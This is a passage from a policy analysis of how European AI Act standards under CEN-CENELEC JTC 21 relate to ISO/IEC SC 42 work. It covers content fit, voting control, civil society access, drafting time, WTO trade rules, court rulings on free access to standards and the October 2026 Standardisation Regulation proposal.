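There is little sign that the package disrupted joint work. It cancelled no projects with SC 42, and several continued as normal. In December 2025, the enquiry on ISO/IEC 24970 was under way and SC 42 was consulting its members on a committee draft of ISO/IEC 23282. By then, SC 42 had approved, with comments, the committee draft of ISO/IEC 42102, a classification of AI methods that it is developing jointly with JTC 21.

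The package may still make homegrown standards more attractive. The European boards can appoint a drafting group and drop a vote when they control the text, but not when the text goes to an ISO ballot. So when a deadline is close, JTC 21 has a faster procedure for its own drafts than for those it shares with SC 42.

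## Do the agreements reconcile EU law with international alignment?

JTC 21 decided to work on its own when writing the standards closest to the AI Act. This could be a sensible division of labour, or it could show that the agreements fail where the law matters most. Which is right depends on what the standards contain, who controls them, how long they take to write and what trade law requires.

### Do international standards protect the right people?

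The main criticism of the content of international AI standards comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published shortly after the Act entered into force in August 2024, argues that these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The Act, by contrast, is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

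For example, a bank's credit-scoring model might wrongly reject a few hundred applicants with unusual careers. The bank would lose little and might accept the risk. But the applicants could be denied a mortgage, so a provider that follows the Act has to take the error seriously. Two companies could therefore follow the same steps to identify, assess and reduce risks and still reach opposite decisions.

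The JRC also objects that international standards often describe how an organisation should work, while the Act sets requirements for each AI system. A document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, which is enough to rule out ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management guidance that Europe has already adopted.

On some subjects, however, the JRC sees international work as a useful base.

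| Subject | The JRC's view of ISO and IEC work | What a harmonised standard should add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Very different aims and definitions of risk | Requirements to find and reduce risks to individuals, backed by testing |
| Data | Leaves out several aspects | Measures tailored to the system's risks, and evidence that they work |
| Transparency | The taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, could be a solid foundation if it covers risks to individuals and society | Rules on what providers must disclose and how |
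| Robustness | Covers some techniques for certain types of system | Criteria for choosing and testing measures |
| Cybersecurity | Some controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family apply | Protection appropriate to the risks of AI systems |

The criticism is strongest where writing a standard means deciding whose interests count, and weaker where it means describing techniques. A Commission official responsible for AI policy took a similar view at a workshop in October 2023, saying that international work often covers the basis of most of the Act's requirements but in many cases needs adjusting. The remark appears in *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025), a report by Workstream 4 of the High-Level Forum (HLF), which advises the Commission on standardisation.

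#### Two layers

Smith sees the logging standards as divided into a technical layer and a legal layer above it. This division offers a way around the JRC's objection, because SC 42 does not have to protect fundamental rights if JTC 21 does so in a separate text.

Whether this counts as alignment depends on the definition. HLF Workstream 4 uses "full alignment" for a single text that is an international standard, a European standard and a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. The homegrown logging standard would not qualify, even if it relied heavily on the international one. The group calls such a difference "non-equivalence" rather than "misalignment", because "misalignment" implies that every standard should match, while some differences may be healthy. By these definitions, Smith's two layers are a permitted difference between standards that share a technical base.

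A manufacturer cares more about whether its product has to change. Suppose the international standard defines how to record an event, and the European one also requires a record whenever a recruiter overrides the software's ranking. The manufacturer would have to build an extra function for Europe, but could keep the same log format. If the European standard only showed which international clauses satisfy the Act, the manufacturer could sell the same product in both markets.

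The layered approach can therefore keep differences small, at least for logging and transparency. It works less well for risk management, because the JRC objects to the definitions in the lower layer, and JTC 21 has to replace the international definition of risk instead of building on it.

### Who controls a shared text?

ISO leads joint projects by default, so countries outside Europe help write and approve a text that may later gain legal effect in the EU. HLF Workstream 4 warns that "strategic competitors" are trying to influence international standards. In October 2026, Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said that Europe must "continue to set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere", according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

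The usual reply is that European countries vote in both systems. A text needs European approval to become a European standard, and European members also have considerable power in ISO. Under ISO's procedural rules, a draft passes only if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

In a committee with 30 participating members, 12 of them European, the Europeans could defeat a draft by all voting against it. To pass a text they want, they would need the votes of at least 11 of the other 18 members, assuming only these 30 vote and none abstains. European members can therefore block an unsuitable text much more easily than they can secure one that fits the AI Act, and they may also disagree among themselves.

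Experts settle much of a standard's content in meetings, so a country's influence depends on whether it can afford to send people as well as on its formal vote. HLF Workstream 4 rated competition from non-European experts as a risk of medium importance. It gave the same rating to the loss of influence over procedure when a committee's secretariat is outside Europe, as with SC 42, whose secretariat is American. It rated the cost of travelling to international meetings and the lack of funding for international work as more important.

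#### Access for civil society

Cost is a particular problem for consumer groups, trade unions and other civil society organisations. Participants in the 2023 workshop said these groups could take part more easily at the European level, where the system formally recognises them, than at the international level, where they are "still poorly accepted".

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in European standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. In February 2026, the European Commission reported their average annual EU funding for all standardisation work in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

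| Organisation | Interests represented | Average annual EU grants |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Some of the four organisations also hold influential positions. SBS leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Yet the Commission acknowledges that the four still have difficulty contributing to international standards. If JTC 21 moves a project to SC 42, the organisations may lose influence even though every European country keeps its vote.

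European drafting also has critics. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, claims that the European bodies working on AI standards are "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". The European Commission replied with results from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

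The questionnaire does not settle the dispute. The Commission holds no official statistics, and JTC 21's membership list does not give experts' professional affiliations. An "independent" expert might also have industry clients. Civil society has better access at the European level, but outsiders cannot easily check how balanced the committee is.

### Does drafting once save time?

A joint project should spare experts, who are scarce in this field, from writing the same text twice. But JTC 21 gets the text only when SC 42 finishes it, and SC 42 has no duty to meet EU deadlines.

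JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), listed a "complex relationship with international standardisation", in both content and timelines, among the committee's challenges in slides from late 2025 titled *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*. Hallensleben proposed adopting international standards wherever possible, with or without changes, and making "judicious use" of parallel development.

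JTC 21 has good reason to prefer adopting finished standards, because it knows what they contain and does not have to wait for them. In parallel development, both the text and the timetable may change. But CEN treats adoption with changes as a last resort, so the chair's advice may be hard to follow for standards that only partly fit the Act.

Participants in the 2023 workshop placed AI standards under the Vienna Agreement because CEN holds JTC 21's secretariat. One group thought this could make alignment harder, since Vienna has more layers of cooperation than Frankfurt. The workshop report adds to the evidence that Vienna applies, but Hallensleben attributes input from ISO and IEC to both agreements, so the question is not fully settled.

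Other difficulties arise within JTC 21. Hallensleben listed conflicting interpretations of the Act, attempts to renegotiate it through standards, and participants who put their own interests above a timely compromise. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance.

Legal assessment may have become simpler. The European Commission has decided to assess the AI Act's standards with its own staff, but it can still use HAS consultants where it lacks expertise. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the consultants' checklist. Direct contact between officials and drafters could prevent misunderstandings, at least in texts that JTC 21 drafts itself.

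Some of the time saved in drafting may also be lost after publication. According to HLF Workstream 4, Europe normally adopts an international standard within one or two months if the text meets European requirements. Citation can take much longer. In data from two CENELEC machinery committees, harmonisation took from less than a year to more than ten years, though the group found inconsistencies in the figures.

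ISO or IEC may publish a new version in the meantime. A company must then choose between the old version, which gives the presumption of conformity, and the new one, which better reflects current practice. AI standards are especially likely to face this problem because the technology changes quickly.

### What does trade law require?

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, where these exist or are about to be completed. The agreement's code of good practice contains a similar rule for standards bodies, which is more relevant to voluntary standards such as JTC 21's. Both rules cover trade in goods, so how they apply to AI sold purely as an online service is less certain.

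Both rules allow exceptions. A government may depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective. The agreement's list of such objectives includes health and safety but is open-ended, so protecting fundamental rights could plausibly qualify. The code for standards bodies has a similar exception, which applies, for example, when an international standard would provide "an insufficient level of protection".

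The EU lost a WTO case over this rule in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, while an international food standard let sellers use the name for related species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body found that the international standard would have served the EU's aims effectively and appropriately.

The JRC's criticism gives the EU a stronger argument for departing from international standards on AI than it had in the sardines case. If an international standard lets a company weigh harm to job applicants against its own objectives, JTC 21 can point to a specific lack of protection. JTC 21 would find it harder to justify a separate European method for measuring accuracy if SC 42 already had a suitable one.

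WTO law also expects standards bodies to use the relevant parts of an international standard, even if the rest is unsuitable. Smith's two layers fit this expectation well. Article 40 of the AI Act fits less well, because it also refers to the Union's "interests", and protecting European companies from competition is not a legitimate objective under WTO law.

#### The High-Level Forum's ratings

HLF Workstream 4 asked its members to rate the gains and risks of each approach. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, led the group, which also included governments, standards bodies, industry associations, trade unions and consumer organisations. The table shows some of their ratings.

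| Rating | International standards | Homegrown standards |
|---|---|---|
| High gain | Lower costs from using one standard worldwide; wider expertise; fewer trade barriers | More European influence over content; closer fit with EU policy; better support for civil society |
| Medium gain | Less duplicated work; more experts available | Simpler planning; possible later use abroad |
| High risk | Weaker reflection of European values; costly participation | Different standards for different markets; too few experts in niche sectors |
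| Medium risk | More competition from non-European experts | Poor interoperability; unsuitable where other countries lead the technology |

Neither approach has a clear advantage in the ratings. International standards score well on cost and expertise, while homegrown ones score well on legal fit and inclusion. Members also saw a high risk, under both approaches, that the formal demands of a standardisation request would distract experts from finding the best technical solution.

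The ratings are opinions that the group could not test against good data. It used machinery as its case study because another group was handling AI, and it found no conclusive data on how far European and international machinery standards diverge. The Commission counted 36% of harmonised machinery standards as international in origin, while CEN and CENELEC counted 30%, partly because they count amendments separately.

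A preliminary analysis in the report found that all of CENELEC's machinery standards that apply broadly across products, and almost 60% of CEN's, came from international work. Standards for specific types of machine were more often European. In AI, by contrast, the broad standards on risk, quality and trustworthiness are the European ones. This is probably because countries agree more about what makes a machine safe than about how AI should treat people.

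At the 2023 workshop, the Commission's internal market department said it was unclear how far ISO and IEC standards open global markets, because regulators elsewhere may choose other standards. If they do, JTC 21 gives up less by departing from SC 42's standards than the ratings suggest.

### Who can read the standards?

Standards bodies finance part of their work by selling standards, but EU courts increasingly treat harmonised standards as law that people must be able to read. This conflict could make international texts harder to use even when their content is suitable.

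In March 2024, in Case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law. *Is it really all about the money*, an academic article on the judgment, predicts serious consequences for European standards bodies that depend on selling standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) says that the Court did not abolish copyright in these standards.

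The dispute soon reached international standards. In September 2024 the Commission decided to grant access to standards owned by ISO and IEC, and in December the two organisations asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision. They argue that the Commission failed to consult them and did not assess the public interest in disclosing international standards, as distinct from harmonised ones, or the possible harm to international relations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). The case still appears to be pending.

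A newer judgment may weaken their position. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had challenged cigarette emission limits that rely on ISO measurement methods. According to IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, the Court of Justice ruled in April 2026 (Case C-155/24) that people must have free access to international standards to which an EU directive refers. Clarke-Williams (2026) reports in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the EU would bear the costs. The Court again left the copyright question open, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026).

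The conflict has already affected harmonisation. *Common Specifications*, a 2025 policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, reports that copyright restrictions had kept standards based on ISO and IEC texts from reaching the Commission. A joint standard could therefore satisfy both committees and the Commission's assessors but still have no legal effect.

This is another reason for JTC 21 to keep the legal layer separate. The EU could make a European standard freely available while ISO continued to sell the technical text it relies on. But if a provider needs the ISO text to follow the European one, the argument for free access may apply to both.

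Access to finished standards also does not make the drafting process transparent. The European Commission maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, which excludes drafts and minutes. The Ombudsman noted in April 2026 that the Court had not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. In November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

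### What would the October 2026 proposal change?

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 regulation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists among the problems behind the revision access to harmonised standards and its effect on the use of international standards in EU rules.

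EUbusiness reports that the proposal calls for stronger EU coordination in international standardisation, to promote European interests in line with WTO principles. If European members agreed on their aims before an ISO vote, they could make better use of their seats. Countries outside Europe might respond by coordinating more closely too.

The Commission also wants dedicated repositories where standards developed under EU law are free to read. This would put the Court's rulings into practice, but ISO and IEC would still need an acceptable arrangement for their own texts.

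Other parts of the proposal could reduce the EU's dependence on joint projects. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and hopes to cut the average development time from six years to four. It would accept interim documents as support for conformity and allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions. It would also clarify when it may use common specifications, which it issues itself. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes these as a back-up when standards are not ready.

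The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements are between standards bodies, so the regulation would not amend them directly. It could still make them less attractive, because a fixed EU deadline is harder to meet when an international committee controls the draft. In their response to consultations in January 2026, before the proposal appeared, CEN and CENELEC stressed the "organic link" that the agreements create between European and international work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act*.

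The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the proposal, so its terms may change. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued on 3 December, Small Business Standards and two other business groups welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation of small companies.
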